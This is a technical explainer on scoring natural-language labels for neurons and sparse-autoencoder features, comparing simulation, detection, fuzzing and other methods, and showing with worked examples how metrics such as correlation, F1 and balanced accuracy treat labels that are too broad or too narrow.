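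In step 4, the scorer's prompt contains a few other neurons with their labels and activations, then the new label, then the tokens of the test text with a placeholder beside each one. At each placeholder, the researchers average the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. If the scorer gives 6 and 10 a 50% probability each, the prediction is 8. This method handles a whole text with one prompt, but it requires access to the model's probabilities for the tokens in that prompt. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide these probabilities, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. The alternative is to use a separate prompt for every token, which is much slower.

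For step 5, write a for the real activation on a token and p for the prediction. The score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the means. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that the sums and means run over all tokens of all the texts together. This is called pooling, and it gives a different result from calculating a correlation for each text and averaging them.

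Suppose a test for the tight end feature has only two texts of six tokens each. One is about a football player, and the other is about the names of months. The feature does not activate on the second text. The activations are invented.

| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | had | Each token about months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "tight end" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
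| Predicted from "American football" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The predictions from "tight end" overestimate one token and correlate at 0.94 with the real activations. The predictions from "American football" contain no information about which words in the football text activate the feature, but they still correlate at 0.42, entirely because they separate that text from the other one.

Real scores are often lower than either of these. When OpenAI announced Bills and colleagues' work, it reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The average score was 0.160 in Chen's sample of 400 neurons from the published data. Some of these labels are bad, but many of the neurons are polysemantic, and no short label would score well on them.

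### Detection

In detection, the scorer reads a whole text and answers 1 if the label fits it and 0 if not, rather than predicting activation values. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. To choose the activating texts, they sort the candidates by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups, and draw ten texts from each, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. They choose the other 100 at random. The scorer sees five texts at a time in shuffled order, with nothing marked, and returns five answers.

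The usual score is balanced accuracy. If the scorer accepts 80 of the 100 active texts and rejects 95 of the 100 inactive ones, the label scores (0.80 + 0.95)/2, or 0.875. Guessing scores 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues assigned labels to features at random, the median score was 0.51.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compute detection scores differently from Paulo and colleagues. They compare only the most strongly active texts with random ones and report the AUC, here the probability that a random active text ranks above a random inactive one. A label that covers only a feature's strongest activations could score well this way and poorly under Paulo and colleagues' procedure, so the two scores are not interchangeable. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that a feature's score can vary a good deal from one sample of texts to the next, even with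 the same procedure.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is named after a kind of software testing that gives programs deliberately faulty input. Researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. In texts that activate the feature, researchers mark the active tokens. The other half of the test uses marks in the wrong places, which researchers have made in two ways.

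EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, described the first in a 2024 blog post. Its researchers drew seven active texts from each of the ten strength groups, marked five correctly, and in the other two marked tokens where the feature was inactive. For a football feature, all the texts would be about football, so the scorer had to know which words in them activate the feature. The researchers write that with Llama 3 70B as the scorer, fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples".

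The other way is to put random marks in texts that don't activate the feature at all. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels and scores, describes its fuzzing test this way, with 100 active and 100 inactive texts and balanced accuracy as the score. This task is much easier, because the scorer can reject marks in a text about tax law without identifying which football words activate the feature. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a label identifies the right tokens. Chen shows that even a rule that doesn't use the label can get the answer from the number and position of the marks.

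Paulo and colleagues' instructions contain worked examples, with answers, that teach the scorer both tasks. Three texts occur in both sets:

| Text | Detection: does it fit? | Tokens marked for fuzzing | Fuzzing: all correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight end with the Patriots | Yes | tight end | Yes |
| A defensive end from LSU | No | defensive, to the | No |
| A tackle and a guard | Yes | line, tackle, tackle, guard | Yes |

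The fuzzing answer for the second text is easy, because "to the" has nothing to do with football positions. The detection answers are more puzzling. A defensive end doesn't count, which suggests a strict reading of "specifically the tight end position", but tackles and guards do, and they aren't tight ends either. In another fuzzing example, "end" in "Defensive end" is a correct mark. A scorer could reasonably disagree with some of these answers because the label is ambiguous. It would be clearer as either "football positions" or "tight ends", and the activations could then show which is better.

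### Labels as search queries

Paulo and colleagues' embedding score treats the label as a search query and the texts as documents, so it doesn't need to ask a language model any questions. An encoder turns each active and inactive text into a vector, and does the same for the label, preceded by an instruction to retrieve related sentences. The cosine between the label and a text is the prediction, and the score is again the AUC. Only the order of the texts matters, so the score needs no baseline for what counts as a high cosine. The encoder has only 400 million parameters, but one with 7 billion did not do much better.

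They also tried a score based on surprise. A language model that has read "text related to banking" should find a sentence about banks easier to predict. For each text x, they calculate

log P(x | label) − log P(x | "Various unrelated sentences"),

which is how much more probable the text becomes when the label replaces an uninformative phrase. The surprisal score is the AUC of this difference. An advantage is that the scorer never has to follow instructions or produce an answer in the right format.

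### Costs and agreement

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B, with 100 active and 100 inactive texts for each. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares only how two methods rank the labels. The costs below are their estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The last column comes from a smaller comparison with people.

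| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, whole text at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | – | – | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The costs for simulation, fuzzing and detection assume Llama 70B as the scorer. Simulating one token at a time would raise the cost of simulation from $3,600 to $18,700, or to $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices go out of date quickly, but the ratios between them should last longer. For the cost of simulating one feature on 100 texts, a researcher could run fuzzing on more than 500 texts.

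Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on individual tokens. Embedding and surprisal, which use only whole texts, agree better with each other (0.79) than with fuzzing or simulation. Detection is in between, with correlations of 0.73 with fuzzing and 0.71 with embedding. Embedding and surprisal agree well with each other but poorly with people, so agreement between scores is not a reliable sign that they're right.

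The scorer's ability also affects these figures. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation between simulation and fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75, and between simulation and detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore arises because simulation is hard and weaker models do it badly.

### Comparison with people

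For the human scores, people read a text along with a label and rated the label 1 (nothing to do with the text), 2 ("vaguely related"), 3 ("incomplete") or 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). They rated 81 labels on a total of 700 texts, with at least five texts per label, and a label's score was its average rating. Paulo and colleagues don't report the number of raters or how well they agreed.

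With only 81 labels, the top three methods are too close to rank. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing's correlation of 0.69, and about 0.43 to 0.73 for simulation's 0.60. The results support the weaker conclusion that all three methods follow human ratings better than embedding and surprisal do. They also suggest that fuzzing follows human ratings about as well as simulation does, while taking less compute.

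The raters' four options make sense only for texts that activate the feature, since on any other text a correct label ought to get a 1. The ratings can therefore show whether a label fits the active texts, but not whether it also fits thousands of inactive ones. A label as broad as "American football" might get a 3 on every text about a tight end. The top option also refers to tokens, which may give fuzzing and simulation an edge over methods that use whole texts. Fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with these ratings is good evidence that it picks out labels people find apt for the examples they see, but much weaker evidence that it catches labels that are too broad.

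### What each method can and cannot see

Paulo and colleagues examined individual features on which the methods disagreed, which are more informative than the averages. One label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The label described the tokens well but included very little about their context. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence, the scorer could match it to the label. But nearly every English text contains such verbs, so the label didn't help predict which texts activate the feature.

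Fuzzing can also miss errors about position. A label for web addresses that contain query parameters (the part that requests specific data) scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to tell marked web addresses from other marked words, but for simulation it had to work out which pieces of each address activated the feature, and the label didn't include that information.

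Embedding is the most limited method, because it compares the general subject of a text with that of the label. One feature was active on words like "plus", and its label mentioned logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, for a score of 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, since the sentence is not about conjunctions. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the active texts mentioned movement, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

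Only simulation accounts for how strong an activation is. If a feature has an activation of 9 on "tight end" and 1 on "guard", a label that gets this backwards would lose points on simulation but not on detection or fuzzing. Labels written by a person for 100 features had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama 70B's labels, but the two sets scored almost the same on fuzzing (0.75 and 0.76) and the same on detection (0.74). The human labels may have been more precise about position or strength in ways that yes-or-no tests don't measure.

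Detection and fuzzing are better at covering weak activations, provided that researchers draw texts from the whole range. For one feature, an explainer given only the strongest examples wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. This broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing, compared with 0.80 for the first. Top-and-random simulation could easily miss this difference, since half its texts come from the top and the random half may contain few activations of any kind. Bills and colleagues, and later Cunningham and colleagues, found much lower scores when they used only random fragments.

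None of these methods can assess a label for a feature that depends on something said a page earlier, because the feature will look arbitrary in an excerpt of 32 or 64 tokens. They also can't test a claim about the model's output, which requires changing the feature and watching the result.

### Does simulation favour broad labels?

EleutherAI's researchers call simulation "biased toward recall". Their example is a feature that is active on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marked every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which proposes four tests for labels, goes further. It claims that simulation tends to favour "broad, high-level explanations", but offers no direct evidence for this.

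The correlation formula itself has no such bias. When a feature is rare and the predictions are simply yes or no,

r ≈ √(precision × recall),

so a loss of precision costs as much as an equal loss of recall. Say that 10 of the 640 tokens in a test are active. If the label "the word 'stop'" catches all 10 along with 10 inactive uses of "stop", its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1, and the correlation is 0.70. If the label "'stop' after 'don't'" catches only five of the active tokens and makes no false alarms, precision and recall change places, and the correlation is still 0.70.

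The bias comes from the choice of texts. Five top fragments and five random ones are unlikely to include a "stop" on which the feature is inactive, so the broad label makes no mistakes and scores 1. The narrow label still loses points for every "won't stop". EleutherAI's researchers acknowledge that detection and fuzzing have the same weakness if their inactive texts are random.

Pooling gives broad labels a second advantage, which is specific to simulation. Chen separates the score into a part earned within texts and a part earned between them:

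r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's own average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The label "American football" gives the same prediction for every token in a text, so η̂ is 1 and the first term vanishes, leaving η, which is 0.42 in the invented example. A label that identifies only the right kind of text can therefore score as high as η, which is large for a feature that stays active throughout a passage.

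The 2023 forum post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an early experiment that compared SAE features with individual entries in the list of numbers passed between a small model's layers. The individual entries had surprisingly good top-and-random scores. Some of them were high throughout passages full of numbers, so a label like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" could separate those passages from random text, even though it explained none of the variation within them. When the researchers scored the top and random fragments separately, the SAE features scored higher on both.

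On Chen's 400 neurons, predictions based only on each text's true average activation would score 0.288 on average, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4 achieved from the labels.

But a broad label can still score badly. The vague label about clauses and movement scored 0.04. Preferring a broader label is also sometimes right. In the same forum post, the label "the dollar sign symbol" scored 0.38 for a feature that was also active on the pound and euro signs, so "currency symbols" would have been broader and more accurate.

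Puri and colleagues' own experiment shows that labels with high simulation scores can have serious errors, but it doesn't show that those errors are mostly excessive breadth either. They took the 10% of features with the highest simulation scores in a set of published labels and compared their average results with those of the whole set. The top features did only slightly better on two of their tests, and worse on purity, which measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly express the concept in its label. A label that is too broad can lower purity, but so can one that describes only one of several things a feature responds to. The explainer had also been trained on labels chosen for their simulation scores, which makes that score a poor guide to the quality of the labels it produces. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger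 and colleagues tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that fit a label and on no others. They also found that even the most confident of Bills and colleagues' labels had high error rates.

The criticism is fair for simulation as researchers usually run it, with top and random fragments pooled into one correlation. Reporting r_w alongside the total would show which labels only identify the right kind of text. Detecting errors like the one about "stop" requires different test texts. If the test included as many inactive uses of "stop" as active ones, the broad label's score would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

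## How scores treat labels that are too broad or too narrow

Every test of a label uses a formula to turn predictions and activations into one number, and some formulas give a wrong label a perfect score. In the six-picture example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the neuron is active only on pets. Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat".

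Intersection over union (IoU) gives each of the four labels a different score. It is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one. "Pet" gets 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.50 and "cat" 0.33. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

Many studies measure recall without calling it that. Typically, people look at the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the label fits them. The score is the share of these pictures that the label fits, so for a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" would score as well as "pet".

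The terms "precision" and "recall" can also mislead, because some papers treat the label as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, which swaps the two. A function name that is too general, such as `get_value` for `get_hash_value`, lowers recall, whereas a feature label that is too general lowers precision.

### A rare feature, worked through

Half of the six pictures activate the pet neuron, so that example doesn't show how much the base rate matters. Suppose a feature responds to tight ends and is active on 100 of 100,000 texts. The label "sport" fits 10,000 texts, including all 100 active ones. The label "tight ends of the New England Patriots" fits 50 of the active texts and no others. The correct label, "tight ends", would score 1 in every row below.

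| Score | "sport" | "tight ends of the New England Patriots" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, all 100,000 texts | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, 50 active and 50 random texts | 0.90 | 0.58 |

"Sport" has a much higher balanced accuracy than the narrow label, even though 99% of the texts it fits don't activate the feature. It fits all 100 active texts and correctly excludes 90,000 of the 99,900 inactive ones, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, so the 9,900 false alarms lower it by only five points. Precision is 1%, because 100 of the 10,000 texts that "sport" fits activate the feature.

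AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, since the two are equal when the predictions are yes or no. Both are the usual scores for detection and fuzzing.

Correlation depends on the sample. The label "sport" scores 0.09 on all 100,000 texts. The last row imitates the top-and-random tests that Bills and colleagues introduced. Fifty random texts contain about five on sport, probably none of them about tight ends. The label therefore gets 50 hits and about five false alarms in the test, compared with 99 false alarms for every hit in the full collection. This raises its correlation to 0.90 and puts the broad label ahead of the narrow one.

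The narrow label's score of 0.58 assumes that the label fits half of the active texts in the test. If the 50 texts it fits are also the 50 with the strongest activations, and the test uses only those as its active texts, the label will score 1. Top-and-random sampling can therefore fail to detect that a label is too broad or too narrow.

Switching to F1 doesn't help if the sample stays the same, since "sport" has an F1 of 0.95 on the 50 active and 50 random texts. Researchers can undo the distortion by weighting the texts. Each active text in the test stands for two in the collection, and each inactive one for about 2,000, so the five false alarms count as about 10,000 and the precision of "sport" is about 0.01 again. But weighting works only if the test includes some false alarms. If a label fits 200 texts, including the 100 active ones, its true precision is 0.5. A sample of 50 random texts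 has a 95% chance of containing none of the other 100, in which case the label looks perfect under any weighting.

Huang and colleagues work out the odds for the original simulation test, with its five random texts. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label adds "2001", and a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n,

which is close to zero for most words.

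### Spoiling a correct label on purpose

To test the formulas themselves, Oikarinen and colleagues describe every evaluation using two lists. List a holds the neuron's activation on each input, and list c records whether the label fits each input. A score is then a function s(a, c), and they show that 19 published evaluation methods have this form. The methods differ in the formula, in the inputs, in whether they use whole inputs or parts such as tokens, and in who or what decides whether the label fits.

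Their two tests start with the correct c and introduce errors into it. In the tests' names, "labels" refers to the labels in this list, not to natural-language labels.

- The missing-labels test changes each 1 in c to 0 with a probability of one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test changes zeros to ones at random until there are about twice as many ones as before. This imitates a label that is too broad.

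A sound score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which that score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and also for simulated neurons that match their label perfectly. The real neurons came from eight setups involving image models and two versions of GPT-2.

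The table gives the results for 12 of the 18 scores they tried. The last column belongs to a separate experiment, described further on.

| Score | Fell when label narrowed | Fell when label broadened | Finding known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
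| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |

The first five scores pass. Cosine here compares the lists a and c, not the meanings of the words in the label. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at each confidence threshold for counting a prediction as a yes.

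Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC and top-and-random correlation fail on broad labels. Top-and-random correlation also fell just short of 90% on narrow ones. Precision fails on narrow labels because removing fitting inputs at random leaves it unchanged on average, so it rises about as often as it falls. Mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on those that don't. When the neuron is rarely active, removing half of the fitting inputs hardly changes either average, so the score hardly changes either.

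The table omits six scores. Versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that treat the label as the truth fail on narrow labels. Spearman correlation fails both tests, with or without top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the results inconclusive for the other two, a version of AUPRC with the roles reversed and a score based on mutual information.

### Why rarity matters

Most of the failures come from the base rate. If a neuron matches its label perfectly and has base rate b, doubling the number of inputs that the label fits lowers balanced accuracy by

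b / (2(1 − b)).

This is a drop of 0.056 at a base rate of 10%, but only 0.0005 at 0.1%, which is too small to notice. F1 drops by a third and IoU by half at any base rate.

The results for real neurons show the same pattern. Oikarinen and colleagues used a set of bird pictures and kept only concepts that occur in at least 5% of them. Balanced accuracy fell for every neuron in the extra-labels test. For the output neurons of GPT-2 XL, each of which predicts one common token, it fell for only 9% of neurons, and SAE features are even rarer than those tokens.

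The cutoff of 0.001 affects the percentages for the failing scores. For one image classifier, balanced accuracy fell for 99.8% of neurons with a cutoff of 0.0001, for 23.1% with the standard cutoff, and for 3.8% with a cutoff of 0.01. Correlation fell for 99.9% with all three. Balanced accuracy lowers the score of nearly all broad labels, but often by a trivial amount, so the 53.7% in the table doesn't mean that it detects half of them.

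Top-and-random correlation fails for the simpler reason that its test inputs usually include none that the broad label gets wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. When they broadened the labels of simulated neurons, the score fell in 22.6% of trials at a base rate of 1% and in 2.7% at a base rate of 0.1%. These rates are close to the chances that at least one of the 25 random inputs is a false alarm, which are 22.2% and 2.5%. In the other trials, the broad label made no mistakes on the test inputs, so no formula could have lowered its score.

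### Real categories and known neurons

The extra-labels test may be unrealistic, because no explainer would write a label that fits tight ends plus random other texts. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated it with real categories. For each of the 1,000 classes of an image classifier, they replaced the correct label with the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Correlation, F1 and IoU still fell for more than 99% of neurons, while recall fell for none.

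They describe the results as "essentially identical" to those for random additions. The same scores pass, but the result for balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 64.5%, and that for top-and-random correlation from 47.5% to 70.1%. The result for balanced accuracy probably rose because real categories often contain more than two classes. Each class makes up 0.1% of the pictures, so adding one class lowers balanced accuracy by 0.0005, which is below the cutoff. Adding two or more makes the drop just larger than the cutoff, so the penalty for a broad label is still tiny.

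The other experiment uses neurons whose function is already known, such as the outputs of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every combination of neuron and candidate label, then checked whether the correct combinations ranked highest. They summarized this as an AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for guessing. The last column of the table above gives the averages over ten setups. Correlation did best, with 0.877, but top-and-random sampling reduced it to 0.661, slightly worse than recall. F1 (0.814), precision (0.804) and balanced accuracy (0.798) were close together, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence for F1.

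The averages don't separate two setups that are useful to compare. In one, the candidates were the 1,000 classes of an image classifier, and nearly every score performed almost perfectly. The other added 400 neurons for broader categories, along with their labels.

| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 |
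| Balanced accuracy | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.999 | 0.437 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |

Many papers show that a score rates the right label above a random one. This is poor evidence that the score would also rate it above an overly broad label, such as "animal", because a test without broad labels can't reveal a bias towards them.

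Cosine has a problem that neither spoiling test reveals. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, cosine's result on the known-label test fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The constant makes every neuron look permanently active, so labels that fit almost everything score highest. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead, which is cosine after subtracting the averages, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

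Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too much on results from output neurons. They consider passing their tests a minimum requirement for a score, rather than proof that the score is good.

### Noise and cost

In most of these experiments, the data set already recorded which inputs fit each label. With a new label, a person or a language model has to decide, and their mistakes can look like faults in the label. If a scorer using the correct label for the tight end feature wrongly accepts 1% of inactive texts, it produces 999 false alarms and 100 hits. The label then gets an F1 of 0.17 and a correlation of 0.30, although its balanced accuracy is still 0.995. F1 and correlation detect broad labels because they are sensitive to false alarms, but this also makes them sensitive to the scorer's mistakes. Their values for rare features are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the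 scorer's error rate.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that paid online raters also make mistakes, misjudging whether a label fits a picture about 13% of the time. At that rate, raters checking 50,000 pictures, 50 of which show a lizard, would wrongly report a lizard in about 6,500.

Natural samples are also expensive. Asking three raters about all 50,000 pictures would cost about $600 per label. A random sample of 90 pictures would cost less, but it would have only a 9% chance of containing any of the 50 lizards.

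The crowdsourcing study's solution is importance sampling. A cheap image model first estimates how well the label fits each picture. The researchers then draw pictures at random, favouring those that seem likely to affect the correlation most, given the estimate and the activation. They weight each picture by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a plain random sample and q is its actual chance. This corrects for the uneven selection, much like the weights in the tight end example. The method needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as plain random sampling for the same accuracy. Combining raters' answers with the model's estimates cut the cost by another factor of about five, to $0.72 per label, with an expected error of around 12%. The trial with real raters covered only five neurons with clear labels, so the error for obscure labels may be larger.

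How many inputs are enough also depends on the score. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the sampling error of several scores. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of inputs that count towards the score. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, m has to be about 185. All inputs count towards accuracy, so 185 random texts are enough. Only active texts count towards recall, and if a feature is active on one text in a thousand, finding 185 of them takes about 185,000 random texts. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy settled down fastest even for rare concepts. It is a good example of a reliable score with little validity, since a label that fits nothing at all would get an accuracy of 0.999 on the tight end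 feature.

Recall is easy to measure because researchers can record activations on millions of texts and keep the active ones. Measuring precision requires texts that fit the label, and finding them means having a scorer read a great many texts. A language model can also write some, but this brings other problems. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated prices for detection, checking one label on 100,000 texts would cost about $6, and checking a million labels this way would cost about $6 million.

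*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI paper, calls precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator. It instead uses a method that describes a feature with token patterns that can include wildcards. Searching even large amounts of text for these patterns takes little compute. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature, and a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05 for another. But they can't replace labels, because they can express only simple features.

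### Which error is more common?

Some labels are clearly too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the programming language Dart, and mentions specific parts of the language. Neuronpedia's label for the feature is web development instructions in general, and texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. The OpenAI paper predicts that such errors will become more serious as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

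Labels can also be too narrow. The crowdsourcing study compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image models. Two methods based on language models had average correlations of about 0.12. A simpler method, which picks a concept from a fixed list to fit the whole range of activations, reached 0.19. The researchers suspect that the language models' labels were often too specific because they were based only on the strongest activations. They expect this to matter less for SAE features, which tend to respond to one thing.

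Huang and colleagues measured both errors on 300 of Bills and colleagues' labels, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and F1 was 0.56. Even these highly rated labels missed half of what activated the neurons, a bigger fault than their excessive breadth. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores, though the simulation scores covered only a narrow range.

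Real labels are often too broad and too narrow at once. For the tight end feature, a label like "football players from Boston" would include quarterbacks and leave out most tight ends. Oikarinen and colleagues make each label either too broad or too narrow, but not both, so their tests don't show whether a score would rank this label above or below "sport".

### Broad labels and vague labels

The label "sport" is broad, but most people would agree on which texts are about sport. A vague label has an unclear meaning, so careful readers disagree about which texts it fits. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean that the neuron is active only on periods, or mostly on periods but also on question marks. They found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of Bills and colleagues' labels, including "mentions of pizza and related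 food items". The related items could include mozzarella, or all Italian food.

The tight end label in Paulo and colleagues' instructions contains both "related to" and "specifically", so its score depends on how the scorer reads it. On a strict reading, it fits the 100 active texts in the example, and its F1 is 1. If it means any football position, it might fit 1,000 texts, and its F1 would be 0.18.

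The missing-labels and extra-labels tests can't show how a score handles vague labels, because they start with a definite list of the inputs that fit. Oikarinen and colleagues' framework allows for some vagueness, since an entry in c can be the share of raters who think the label fits. But F1 and IoU require yes-or-no values, so the researchers round these shares. The score then ignores disagreement among raters, because an input that 11 of 20 accept counts the same as one that all 20 accept.

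A clear label can also be uninformative because many features share it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) mentions a set of published labels in which 101 features have the label "plural nouns". Labels should therefore be tested on texts that activate similar features.

Huang and colleagues suggest that explainers could write in a restricted form of English, or even in a programming language, so that nobody has to guess which inputs a label covers. This would make scores easier to interpret, but the labels would lose the main advantage of plain language, which is that people can read it without training.

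## Picking the right feature or function from its label

The label "plural nouns" may be accurate for all 101 features that share it, but nobody could use it to tell them apart. Scoring by discrimination tests for this problem by giving a person or language model a label and a set of similar items, and asking them to pick the item that the explainer was describing. Researchers know which item that was, so they don't need a reference name, and the method would work on malware as well as on features.

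### The cost of a vague label

The reader usually ranks all the candidates by how well the label fits them. Top-1 accuracy is the share of labels for which the right item comes first. Recall at K is the share for which it is among the first K. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the right item's position in the list. If the right items for three labels come first, third and tenth, top-1 accuracy is 0.33, recall at 5 is 0.67, and MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 1/10)/3, or 0.48.

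Suppose a label fits m candidates equally well, and each is equally likely to be the one the explainer was describing. The reader has to guess among them, so expected top-1 accuracy can't exceed 1/m. Likewise, expected recall at K can't exceed K/m for K ≤ m, and expected MRR can't exceed (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)/m.

The same loss can be expressed in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of candidates. Finding one item among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. If the label leaves m candidates, the reader still needs log₂ m bits, so the label has supplied at most

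log₂ N − log₂ m = log₂(N/m).

With 10,853 candidates, the limits are as follows.

| Candidates the label fits | Top-1 accuracy | Recall at 5 | MRR | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.293 | 10.1 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 4.4 |

Top-1 accuracy gives low scores to labels that are nearly specific enough. A label that fits ten functions rules out 99.9% of the candidates, yet its top-1 accuracy is at most 0.1. For an analyst willing to open ten functions, recall at 10 would be a more relevant score, and this label's could be as high as 1.

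The limit also applies to a whole set of labels. Suppose an explainer gives 10,853 functions only 2,000 different names, and each name fits only the functions that have it. On average, the reader will be right about one function per name, so top-1 accuracy will be 18%.

### Searching 10,853 functions

In *Decoupling is a Necessity*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test on this scale for decompiled code. Their system, ReSource, uses language models to rewrite a decompiler's output to resemble the original source. The 700 test functions had been either optimized by a compiler or obfuscated, which means deliberately made hard to follow. GraphCodeBERT, an encoder for code, turned the rewritten functions and 10,853 source functions into vectors. The researchers then checked whether each rewritten function's true source was among its closest matches.

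| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSource | 68% | 80% | 83% |
| FidelityGPT | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| LLM4Decompile | 51% | 59% | 61% |
| DeGPT | 50% | 61% | 65% |

A random guess would have a top-1 accuracy of about 0.01%.

Before the search, the researchers replaced every function's name with FUNC and deleted the comments, because a name could have revealed the match. The test therefore measures how well the systems recover code, not how well they name it.

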